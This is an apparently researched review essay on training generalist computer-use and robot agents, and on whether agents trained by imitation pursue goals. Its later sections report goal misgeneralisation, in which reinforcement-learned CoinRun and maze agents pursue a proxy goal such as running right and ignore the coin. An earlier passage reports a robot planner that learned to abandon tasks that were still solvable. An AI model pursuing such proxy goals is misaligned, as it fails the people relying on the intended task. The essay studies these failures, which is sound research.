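SEAgent starts from UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already operate a computer from screenshots by issuing clicks and keystrokes. Sun and colleagues trained it on five programs: a code editor (VS Code), an image editor, a media player, a word processor and a slide editor. A language model generates practice tasks that progress from simple ones, such as adding a rectangle to a slide, to harder ones, such as adding a green rectangle with 50% transparency. The agent attempts the tasks, and a judge model uses the screenshots to label its steps as correct or mistaken.

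Before this training, the model completed 11.3% of the test tasks. Reinforcement learning on all five programs at once raised that to 30.6%. Training a separate specialist for each program gave 32.2%, with each specialist tested on its own program. Sun and colleagues then collected 3,500 successful recordings from the specialists and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. Their results include a generalist with only supervised training, at 27.9%, which is probably this model. A further round of reinforcement learning on all five programs produced the final generalist, at 34.5%. (People completed 74.5% of the tasks.)

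If that reading of the 27.9% is right, copying lost about four points of the specialists' performance, and the last round of practice added more than six.

The later stages differ by only a handful of successes. The VS Code scores are consistent with 23 tasks attempted three times each, which would mean the directly trained agent succeeded in 25 of 69 attempts, the specialist in 26 and the final generalist in 28. The final generalist led both on all five programs, so luck is unlikely to explain its whole advantage. But it also benefited from more training, since each of the five specialists had gone through three phases of practice. Sun and colleagues don't report how well direct training would have done with the same total amount of training.

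SEAgent's reinforcement learning is itself partly imitation. The reward for an action $a$ is

$$r = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{type}(a) = \text{type}(a_T)\big] + r_{\text{dist}}(a, a_T),$$

where $a_T$ is an action from an earlier attempt that the judge labelled correct, and $r_{\text{dist}}$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two are. If the agent earlier clicked a menu button and the judge approved, a new click in the same place earns close to 2, and a click elsewhere on the screen earns less. So the agent gets its reward for agreeing with its own approved actions, rather than for finishing the task.

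Rewarding agreement with the approved steps still worked much better than cloning them, giving 34.8% against 23.2% in a test on VS Code. Adding a penalty for steps the judge marked as mistakes raised these to 37.7% and 30.4%. Both methods depended on the judge. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge they had trained for the job with an ordinary vision-language model, cloning and reinforcement learning both left the agent slightly worse than it had started.

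### A generalist that beat its four teachers

Much of the same group tried a shorter version of this route on scientific software in *CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). In their agent, a planner with 32 billion weights writes out what to do next, and a fixed version of UI-TARS turns each instruction into clicks. They trained four specialist planners by reinforcement learning, for programs in algebra, biochemistry, mapping and astronomy. They then trained a fresh planner on about 770 recordings of the four specialists' successful attempts, with no further reinforcement learning.

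Each agent attempted every task eight times. The planner model succeeded in 7.57% of attempts before training, the specialists averaged 14.39%, and the generalist that copied them averaged 21.04%. The generalist beat the specialists on all four programs, and in mapping it scored nearly twice as high (14.71% versus 7.72%).

Sun and colleagues credit the result to better reasoning and broader knowledge across the programs. Filtering may be a simpler explanation for some of it. The specialists succeeded in only about one attempt in seven, and the student copied only the successes, so it learned from play far better than its teachers' average. Gato's filter works the same way. Training four separate students, each on the successes of one specialist, would show how much the combination added, but CODA doesn't include that test.

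Some of the recordings also showed failed attempts. When Sun and colleagues checked their best judge on scientific tasks, about 30% of the attempts it marked as successful had failed.

CODA also reports that reinforcement learning on all the programs together worked less well, but gives no figures. It shows that a generalist trained to copy specialists can surpass them, but not how much better this approach is than direct training.

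### Scoring the student's own actions

The robots in Robo-MOPD take instructions from a planner, a language model that receives camera images and calls tools to do things like locate an object or move the gripper. Existing controllers carry out the movements and stay fixed throughout. One robot is an arm at a table, tested on the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, and the other moves around a kitchen and is tested on RoboCasa365. Their tools are incompatible, so a planner trained for one robot can't run the other.

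Liu and colleagues trained a specialist planner for each robot, first on demonstrations and then through six rounds of reinforcement learning. The student starts from the same nine-billion-weight model and is trained on demonstrations from both robots. It then acts in simulation, where the specialist for the robot it is controlling scores every reasoning and tool-call token the student produces in the turns selected for training.

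This is *on-policy distillation*, in which a student learns from a teacher in situations that the student's own policy reached. DAgger also trains the student in such situations, but its expert supplies the action it would have taken, while the specialist here only rates the student's action. Liu and colleagues took the method from language-model training, where they say developers use it to combine specialists in different subjects.

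For a token $y$ that the student produced after the text and images $s$, the score is

$$A = \ln \pi_{\text{specialist}}(y \mid s) - \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid s),$$

limited to the range from −3 to 5. Suppose the student chose a coordinate for the gripper with a probability of 0.5. If the specialist gives that coordinate 0.05, the score is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and training makes the student less likely to choose it. If the specialist gives it 0.9, the score is about 0.6 and the student becomes more likely to choose it. When the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero and nothing changes.

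The loss for the token is basically $-A\rho$, where $\rho$ is the student's current probability for $y$ divided by its probability when the student acted. To prevent large jumps within a round, the update stops pushing $\rho$ up once it reaches 1.28, or down once it reaches 0.8.

Averaged over the student's own choices, the score equals

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{specialist}}(y \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid s)},$$

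which is the negative of a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Gato's cloning loss is high when the student gives a low probability to something the expert did. This one is high when the student does something the specialist would rarely do. A student can therefore settle on one of several methods the specialist uses, without having to reproduce all of them.

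The score doesn't depend on the task's outcome. In each round the student attempts every sampled scene six times, and Liu and colleagues use the outcomes only to skip a scene if all six attempts succeed, since the student has already mastered it. They keep scenes where all six fail. Direct reinforcement learning can't use those scenes, because here it learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. An attempt can run to 100 turns, and failure alone also doesn't show which turn went wrong.

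### How Robo-MOPD compared

Liu and colleagues tested several ways of getting one planner for both robots:

| Planner | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa365 |
|---|---|---|
| Student after demonstrations only | 62.4% | 36.4% |
| Two separate specialists | 71.0% | 42.8% |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| Cloning the specialists' successful episodes | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on both robots | 65.8% | 46.4% |
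| Robo-MOPD | 72.9% | 44.8% |

The largest difference came on LIBERO-10, the part of LIBERO-PRO with the longest tasks, where Robo-MOPD succeeded in 41.5% of episodes and direct reinforcement learning in 28.5%. Cloning succeeded in 29.0%. Both cloning and direct reinforcement learning ended slightly below the student's 31.0% before training. Cloning's decline fits the earlier evidence on compounding errors.

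These results come from one training run per method. The 13-point gap is 83 successes to 57 in 200 episodes, which is hard to attribute to chance in testing. Robo-MOPD's lead over the specialists is much less secure, at about 15 episodes in 800 on LIBERO-PRO and five in 250 on RoboCasa365. Its average over the two benchmarks was 58.5% after the fifth round of training, 55.1% after the seventh and 58.9%, the reported figure, after the eighth. The specialists averaged 56.9%, so whether Robo-MOPD beats them depends on the round.

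On the kitchen robot, direct reinforcement learning did slightly better than Robo-MOPD. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the specialist's modest score of 42.8%. A student that learns only from a specialist's scores has little to gain once it matches the specialist, whereas one that learns from success and failure can keep improving. They acknowledge this as a general limit of the method and propose combining the two signals. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference is small, at four episodes in 250.

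The student also picked up its teacher's habit of giving up. A planner can end an episode early by calling a "finish" tool, and the LIBERO-PRO specialist did this in 13.4% of its failures. The student at first gave up on unsolved tasks in 1.0% of all episodes. This rose to 6.8% after training with Robo-MOPD, compared with 2.6% after direct reinforcement learning. It usually stopped late, after about 78 of the 100 turns. Liu and colleagues present this as learning to stop when a task is beyond recovery, which saves time. But in the scenes they checked where the student had given up, the other planners failed on only 62.8%, so some of those tasks were possible.

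Liu and colleagues matched the amount of practice more carefully than the other studies. Each trained method used 3,072 episodes on the same sampled scenes for the merging stage, not counting the specialists' own six rounds of reinforcement learning. Robo-MOPD made more updates, 268 to 224, because it kept the scenes where every attempt failed, but it passed direct training's final average after 142 updates. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether extra practice would have helped direct training. It might not have helped much on LIBERO-PRO, where direct training's best score in any round was 67.1%.

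### When there are hundreds of specialists

In Robo-MOPD, the student queries two specialists as it learns. Adalibieke and colleagues trained one specialist for each recorded hand movement and its variations. They started from 505 movements, so they probably had several hundred specialists. With that many, they trained the student to imitate recordings of the specialists' successes instead of querying the specialists during training.

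The cloned student had a 62.2% success rate on unfamiliar movements, compared with 43.0% for an agent trained directly by reinforcement learning (PPO) on the same training movements with the same reward. On 245 movements with five objects that neither agent had handled in training, the student did slightly worse, with 24.1% success to the other agent's 25.7%, a difference of four movements.

The network trained by reinforcement learning to correct the student adjusts the target movement, the student's information about the object and the student's final commands. Adding it raised success to 89.0% on unfamiliar movements and 46.1% on unfamiliar objects. Like SEAgent, the complete system therefore starts with specialists, then copies them, then uses reinforcement learning on all the tasks.

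A hybrid method also beat plain cloning. It trains one network by reinforcement learning with an added loss for departing from the specialists' actions, and reached 76.1% on unfamiliar movements and 39.6% on unfamiliar objects. Adalibieke and colleagues rebuilt this method from its published description and left out one component, so the original might do better. They don't report matching the amount of computation across methods for any of these comparisons.

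### Reinforcement learning on many tasks at once

The best case for direct training comes from Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They started with $\pi_{0.5}$, an existing robot policy that takes images and instructions as input, and had it practise picking up household objects in simulated homes. They varied the number of training tasks from 1 to 144 and tested the trained policies on objects and rooms that were not used in training.

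They compared three ways of learning from this practice:

- *Filtered fine-tuning* clones the policy's own successful attempts, much as RoboCat learns from its practice, though without retraining from scratch.
- *Best-of-N* leaves the policy unchanged and trains a separate network, the *critic*, to estimate the future reward of an action. At each decision the policy proposes 32 candidates and the robot carries out the one the critic rates highest.
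- *OGPO* also trains a critic, then updates the policy to produce actions that the critic rates highly.

When Korniak and colleagues trained a policy on a single task, it got better at that task and worse with unfamiliar objects. With more tasks, the two methods that use a critic began to improve on tasks they had not been trained on. At best, success rose by 58 percentage points over the starting policy in unfamiliar rooms and by 39 points with unfamiliar objects. Filtered fine-tuning gained much less. Training with one object in up to 16 rooms hardly helped with other objects, while training with many objects helped with both new objects and new rooms.

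What the critic learned seems to have transferred to objects of similar shape. For example, practice with spatulas helped with knives. Changing the policy itself sometimes made performance worse. After training on 144 tasks, OGPO succeeded with an unfamiliar wine bottle in 12% of attempts, well below the starting policy, while Best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged, reached 44%.

The study compares generalists with single-task experts, not with agents trained to copy those experts, so it doesn't show that direct training is better. The experts did slightly better than the generalists on the training tasks, and copying might pass that advantage on to a generalist. But the study weakens the old argument that reinforcement learning on many tasks at once fails because the tasks interfere. With the same amount of practice data, one Best-of-N run on 16 tasks took 2.9 times fewer training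 steps than 16 separate runs to reach similar performance. Copying specialists requires the separate runs and then more training to imitate them.

On the LIBERO robot tasks, the generalists fell further behind the single-task experts, and practice on some tasks made the policy worse at others. Korniak and colleagues attribute this to the extreme differences between LIBERO's tasks. LIBERO-PRO, which adapts those tasks, is also where copying specialists had its clearest advantage over direct training. The two studies train different parts of a robot's software, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if specialists are most useful when tasks have little in common.

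Critics that predicted a whole distribution of returns did badly across several tasks, although predicting distributions had greatly helped scaled Q-learning on Atari. Korniak and colleagues suspect that the returns vary too much from task to task, which resembles the differing reward scales that Rusu and colleagues blamed in 2015 for the failure of their joint DQN.

Korniak and colleagues trained each method three times, which makes their results firmer than Robo-MOPD's single runs, though all the tests were in simulation.

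### What the students could already do

Most of these agents had useful skills before they were trained by either method. UI-TARS completed 11.3% of SEAgent's test tasks, and the model behind Robo-MOPD completed 20.1% on average before any training on the robots. Korniak and colleagues chose their training tasks so that the starting policy succeeded about 30% of the time. Those skills came largely from text, images and demonstrations that people had produced. Gato learned its control skills from recordings of other agents, and nearly all of those agents had learned by reinforcement learning without human examples.

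This difference matters most for direct training. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. A pretrained agent produces them from the start, but an untrained network playing dozens of games has to find them by chance in each one. Korniak and colleagues list as a limitation that they could use only tasks where the starting policy already made progress. Their results therefore don't show that a single agent could have learned Gato's 596 control tasks from reward.

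Pretraining probably makes copying easier too, because the specialists and the student start from the same model, so the student already shares most of their behaviour. But a shared starting point doesn't make the specialists interchangeable. Averaging the weights of the two Robo-MOPD specialists, which began as identical networks, gave a worse planner than the student was before it learned from them.

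Of these cases, the robot hand is the closest to Gato, because its specialists learned control by reinforcement learning instead of starting from a general pretrained model. However, the movements they learned to follow came from a generator of human hand motion. The robot hand is also the only case where plain cloning, the method Gato uses, beat direct training, and it did so only on new movements of familiar objects.

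## Do these agents pursue goals or only repeat what their experts did?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether Gato or JAT pursues goals or only repeats what its experts did. Researchers have tested related agents, including robot policies that learned from demonstrations and a chess network that learned by behaviour cloning. When the goal changed, the robot policies mostly kept doing the task they were trained on. The chess network found good moves in many positions unlike its training data, but it played badly when the object of the game changed.

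Scores on the training tasks can't distinguish pursuing a goal from repeating what the experts did, as the Krull example showed. An agent pursues a goal when it chooses actions for their outcomes, and whether it does so becomes clear when the familiar actions stop working.

### Four tests

| Test | Example | An agent that pursues the goal | An agent that repeats its expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | Close a doorway that the expert always used | Looks for another way round | Walks up to the closed door |
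| Change the goal | Ask for blue on green instead of red on blue | Stacks blue on green | Stacks red on blue |
| Offer a better means | Open a shortcut | Takes it | Goes the long way |
| Remove the expert's cue | Switch off the dashboard light that came on when the expert braked | Still brakes for pedestrians | Drives on |

The change has to be absent from the recordings. If the expert sometimes found the door shut and went round, the agent could just copy the detour. The agent also needs the skills the test requires, since an agent that steers badly will fail to get round an obstacle whatever it is trying to do. The expert should face the same test, because an agent that fails where its expert fails may just be imitating it well.

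If an agent regularly takes a shortcut that no expert ever took, its behaviour is hard to explain as copying. Ignoring the shortcut is weaker evidence that the agent only copies, because it may be pursuing the goal without having noticed the shortcut.

### A formal measure

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The measure is how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

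In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. It can tell which end, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal and express it as a utility, here $U = 1$ for getting the cheese and $U = -1$ for missing it.
2. For each level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. For a single choice, these policies have the form
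$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(s,a')}},$$
where $\beta = 0$ gives random choices and a large $\beta$ nearly always gives the best one.
3. Find the $\beta$ that predicts the mouse best. With $\beta = \ln 2$, the policy goes towards the cheese with probability $2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8$, exactly as the mouse does.
4. Compare the average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this policy with that of a random guess. The policy gets $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$ and the guess gets $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the score is 0.19.

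A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to it 80% of the time, because $\beta$ can be negative. The two behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental.

With several decisions, the score adds up over all of them:

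$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right].$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of options at step $t$, and $\pi_\beta$ now weights each action by the future utility it leads to. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. If the agent's possible goals are unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior.

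MacDermott and colleagues tested this score on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff, a goal and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent off course. The score fell when they enlarged the goal area, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. It also fell towards zero as they made a good policy act at random more often, so a clumsy student would score below its expert even if both pursued the same goal.

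A bigger problem for judging a student is that the score describes its behaviour only under the conditions in which it was measured. Suppose the cheese was always on the right in training, and one mouse learned only to turn right. It always gets the cheese there and scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that follows the smell. If the cheese is on the left half the time, the mouse that turns right reaches it only half the time and scores 0, while the other mouse still scores 0.69. So measuring a student on its training tasks would miss the difference between pursuing a goal and repeating a learned action. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying how behaviour changes under interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

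The result also depends on which outcomes one measures. Any policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so the mouse that always turns right gets the highest rating for the goal of turning right. For Pong, one would define the goal by the score rather than by joystick movements. Computing the measure requires running other policies in the environment, which may be infeasible in large environments.

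Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One objection is that a goal can be described in more or less detail. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and both goals often predict the same strokes. They also point out that the framework treats the agent as acting alone. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

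This problem is a good reason not to conclude from one number that Gato "has goals". It matters less for the four tests, which compare two specific predictions about one agent in a situation where the predictions differ, such as whether it runs to the coin or to the right.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method by Everitt and others that would help assess less skilled students. It estimates an agent's capabilities, works out the best behaviour possible with them, and measures how close the agent comes to that behaviour.

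### Three views of what copying passes on

One view is that copying a goal-directed policy copies its goal-directedness. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) depends only on what an agent does, so a perfect copy has the same score as its expert and passes every test the expert passes, regardless of how the copy was produced.

The theoretical paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control, the paper puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in control. The requests for help also quickly become rare. But Gato can't ask its experts for help. It learned from recordings of the situations its experts reached, and two imitators that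 agree on every recorded step can still behave differently in a new situation, such as facing a shut door that was always open in the recordings.

Others argue that training without an outcome signal doesn't push a student to find methods its experts didn't use. Gato's loss depends on whether the model predicts the recorded action, not on what the action achieves. If no expert in the recordings took the shortcut, training never favoured networks that would take it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses training models to predict humans, similarly argues that there is no reason to believe a model trained by pure imitation would become more capable than the people it imitates.

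The chess students that averaged out their teachers' blunders are a partial exception, though they did it by choosing moves the teachers already favoured. The argument is also incomplete, because a network can behave in ways that training didn't favour. What it does in new situations depends on the rule it happened to learn.

The remaining view is that the answer depends on the training data. Suppose experts walk to a visible goal on an open grid of 9 by 9 cells. If the goal is always in the top right corner, "go up and right" predicts every move. If the goal can be anywhere, the network would have to memorise moves for 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of position and goal, whereas the rule "move closer to the goal" covers them all. That rule may be the easiest for the network to learn, and it also works for combinations missing from the recordings.

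An agent that has learned only to move closer to its goal will walk into a wall in its way. To learn detours, it probably needs recordings of experts going around many different obstacles. On this view, the more varied an agent's recordings, the more flexibly it pursues goals.

One could distinguish these views by training two clones of the same goal-directed expert, one on narrow recordings and one on varied ones. If copying alone passes on goal pursuit, both clones should pass the tests that the expert passes. If a clone also needs an outcome signal, both should fail. If goal pursuit depends on varied recordings, the clone trained on them should do much better.

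### What the students' results show

Some of the results on Gato and its successors look like goal pursuit, but most of them have a simpler explanation.

Reed and colleagues describe Gato's end-of-episode prompts as a form of goal conditioning. In training, though, the prompt always came from the same expert and task as the sequence that followed, so the network could use it as a label for whose behaviour to predict. A proper test would be to give Gato an end-of-episode prompt showing an outcome that no expert had produced. If Gato then produced it, the prompt would be working as a goal.

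Gato trained on new demonstrations of blue-on-green stacking before it was tested on the task, so the experiment shows that it could learn the task quickly, not that it could adopt a new goal.

High scores on unfamiliar tasks aren't good evidence of goal pursuit either. Sridhar and colleagues' Retrieve and Play rule simply repeats the action from the nearest recorded state. It doesn't represent outcomes, yet it beat JAT on most of the new tasks.

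Return conditioning comes closer to goal pursuit, because the network plays differently when its target return changes. But the student in the earlier junction example fails to find a better means, taking the nearby prize although the recordings together contain a better route.

The best evidence that these agents pursue goals comes from students that copied whole learning histories. In Dark Room, such a student can find a goal in a new place, a mild version of the test in which the goal changes. This fits the view that varied data matters, because students trained on too few goals didn't improve on new ones. It also fits the view that copying passes on goal pursuit, because the experts in those recordings were learning to find reward. Nobody has shown that the student would look for a new route if a wall cut off the old one.

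### Why Gato's internals don't settle it

Reed and colleagues also overlaid Gato's attention weights on frames from Breakout and block stacking. The weights came from selected attention heads (the parallel units that compute them) in the first of the model's 24 layers. They conclude that attention clearly tracks the objects and regions that matter for the task.

An agent that is trying to keep the ball in play has to follow the ball, but so does a network that only predicts an expert's next paddle move. The images show which parts of the screen the network uses, but not what it uses them for.

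The clusters in Gato's activations have the same weakness. They are also based on averages over 128 tokens, or about six timesteps in Atari, which would hide most signs of a plan. If Gato represented the outcome it was working towards, and that outcome changed from moment to moment, the averaging would blur it.

It would be more useful to find a representation of the intended outcome inside the agent, then alter it and see whether the agent's behaviour changed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) covers part of this for a language model navigating to a goal on a grid. The researchers first compared the model's moves with optimal ones across different grid sizes, numbers of obstacles and goal structures. They then used probes, which are small models that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. The probes recovered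 a coarse map, with the agent's approximate position and the goal's location, and plans several steps long. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map and these plans. After the model had reasoned about its move, its activations held less information about the map and more about the next action.

That agent is a language model and was not trained to imitate game-playing experts. The same paper states that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. But similar probes and the four tests would work on JAT, which is public.

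### Robots that ignore a new target

The models most similar to Gato that researchers have tested this way are *vision-language-action models*, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate large sets of robot demonstrations. Like Gato, these models copy demonstrations, but they didn't learn mainly from reinforcement-learned experts.

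Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. The models originally succeeded between 76.5% and 97.6% of the time. When the researchers changed the goal by naming a different object in the same scene, such as "pick up the tomato sauce" instead of "pick up the alphabet soup", success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original target.

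This wasn't because the new sentence was hard to understand. When the researchers left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, did about as well on one group of tasks, so it can't have needed the instruction there. But it did clearly worse on the longest tasks.

Fei and colleagues also changed the robot arm's starting pose, which is close to blocking the usual route because the practised movement no longer leads to the object. The success rate of one model, $\pi_0$, dropped from 94.2% to 6.6%. This may reflect a lack of skill rather than the lack of a goal, since a model that can't control the arm from a new position will fail whatever its goal is.

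In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe behaviour that is harder to excuse in this way. They instructed a robot arm to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movements as it had for the original instruction. An agent trying to get salad dressing into a basket would have had no reason to grasp at air or pick up the soup.

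They also found a model that could put a bowl on a stove and turn on the stove, but consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction. The newest model they tested, $\pi_{0.5}$, did somewhat better than the others when objects were in new positions. It succeeded 38% of the time on one group of these tasks, where the other two models scored zero.

The recordings probably explain much of this. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny changes in the starting positions. If a given scene nearly always goes with the same task, a student can predict the demonstrations without reading the instruction or checking where the bottle is. The scene is then a misleading cue, like the dashboard light.

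Imitation doesn't always lead to this. Liu and colleagues' language-model planner succeeded in most LIBERO-PRO episodes after training on demonstrations alone. But much of its flexibility came from its pretraining and from the fixed controllers that carried out its commands.

### When the expert has the wrong goal

An agent that learns from reward can fail the same tests. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The computer generates each level, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

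They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its reward specified. They define it by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The sum on the left runs over possible goals $R$ and the one on the right over fixed policies $d$ that pursue no goal. Each $\eta$ measures how plausible a goal or policy was beforehand. If $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average while the reward is low, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. One could in principle apply the same comparison to a cloned student, but it is intractable for large environments, and the researchers computed it only for a small grid.

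Agents learned wrong goals in other games too. Agents that had learned to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a maze where only opening chests earned reward, agents trained with few keys and many chests learned to value the keys. When keys were plentiful, they collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward.

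Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find coins everywhere else. So even when an agent learns from reward, the goal it learns depends on which goals the training levels rule out.

A student that copied a CoinRun expert would presumably inherit its wrong goal, but no study appears to have tested this. If the recordings came only from levels with the coin at the end, running right and getting the coin would lead to the same moves, and the student could learn either goal. If they also included levels with the coin elsewhere, the student would learn from an expert that runs past coins. Gato's filter wouldn't necessarily correct this, because it would keep the episodes in which the expert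 earned its reward, and in many of these the expert would have reached the coin only because it was in the way as the expert ran right.

The CoinRun agents had an outcome signal throughout training and still learned a habit that happened to match it. This weakens the argument that a student doesn't pursue goals because it lacks an outcome signal.

### Chess positions that the student never studied

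Chess is a good test of goal pursuit because the goal is clear and the expert plainly pursues it. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish, a chess program that finds its moves by searching ahead. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in about 528 million positions, and the transformer learned to predict the move with the highest score. Its only input is the current board, and it does no search.

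Transformers trained on Stockfish's annotations, a method from Ruoss and colleagues (2024), have reportedly played at grandmaster level. Stockfish isn't a reinforcement-learned policy, so this is similar to what Gato does but not the same.

Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed every position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece, such as a position with three white queens. They then tested the student on those and on stranger ones:

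| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one kind than normal | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Agreement with Stockfish understates the student's play when several moves are about equally good, as at the start of a game. Puzzles with a single good move are a fairer test. The student fully solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with unusual sets of pieces. It had clearly learned something more general than which move goes with which position, as one would expect from hundreds of millions of varied examples. But the same tactics recur in both kinds of puzzle, so the results are better evidence of transferable skill than of choosing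 moves for their consequences.

Whole games against weakened versions of Stockfish were harder. The student came third of six players in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, where the aim is the same but memorised openings are useless.

The student came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture all of White's pieces instead of giving checkmate. The researchers report that the student won 76 of its 250 games as Black, but their results table shows 205 wins for its opponents and no draws, which leaves 45. The 76 seems to be the total for both colours, since the student also won 31 games as White.

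The student's 45 wins don't necessarily show that it adapted to a new goal. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, so it could win some games by habit. Horde is also a less fair test than giving a robot a new instruction, because nothing in the student's input indicated that the object of the game had changed.

A student can also fail to pursue its expert's goal because it lacks information. This student often let games end in a draw by repeating the same position three times, which a player trying to win would avoid. It sees only the current board, so it cannot tell whether a position has come up before.

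Evidence that a chess network looks ahead would bear more directly on whether it chooses moves for their consequences. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues reported signs of learned look-ahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, another chess program. Leela follows the approach of DeepMind's AlphaZero, though, which learned by playing millions of games against itself and used search to choose its moves. The finding therefore shows that a network can learn to look ahead, but not that it can learn this from recordings of an already trained expert.
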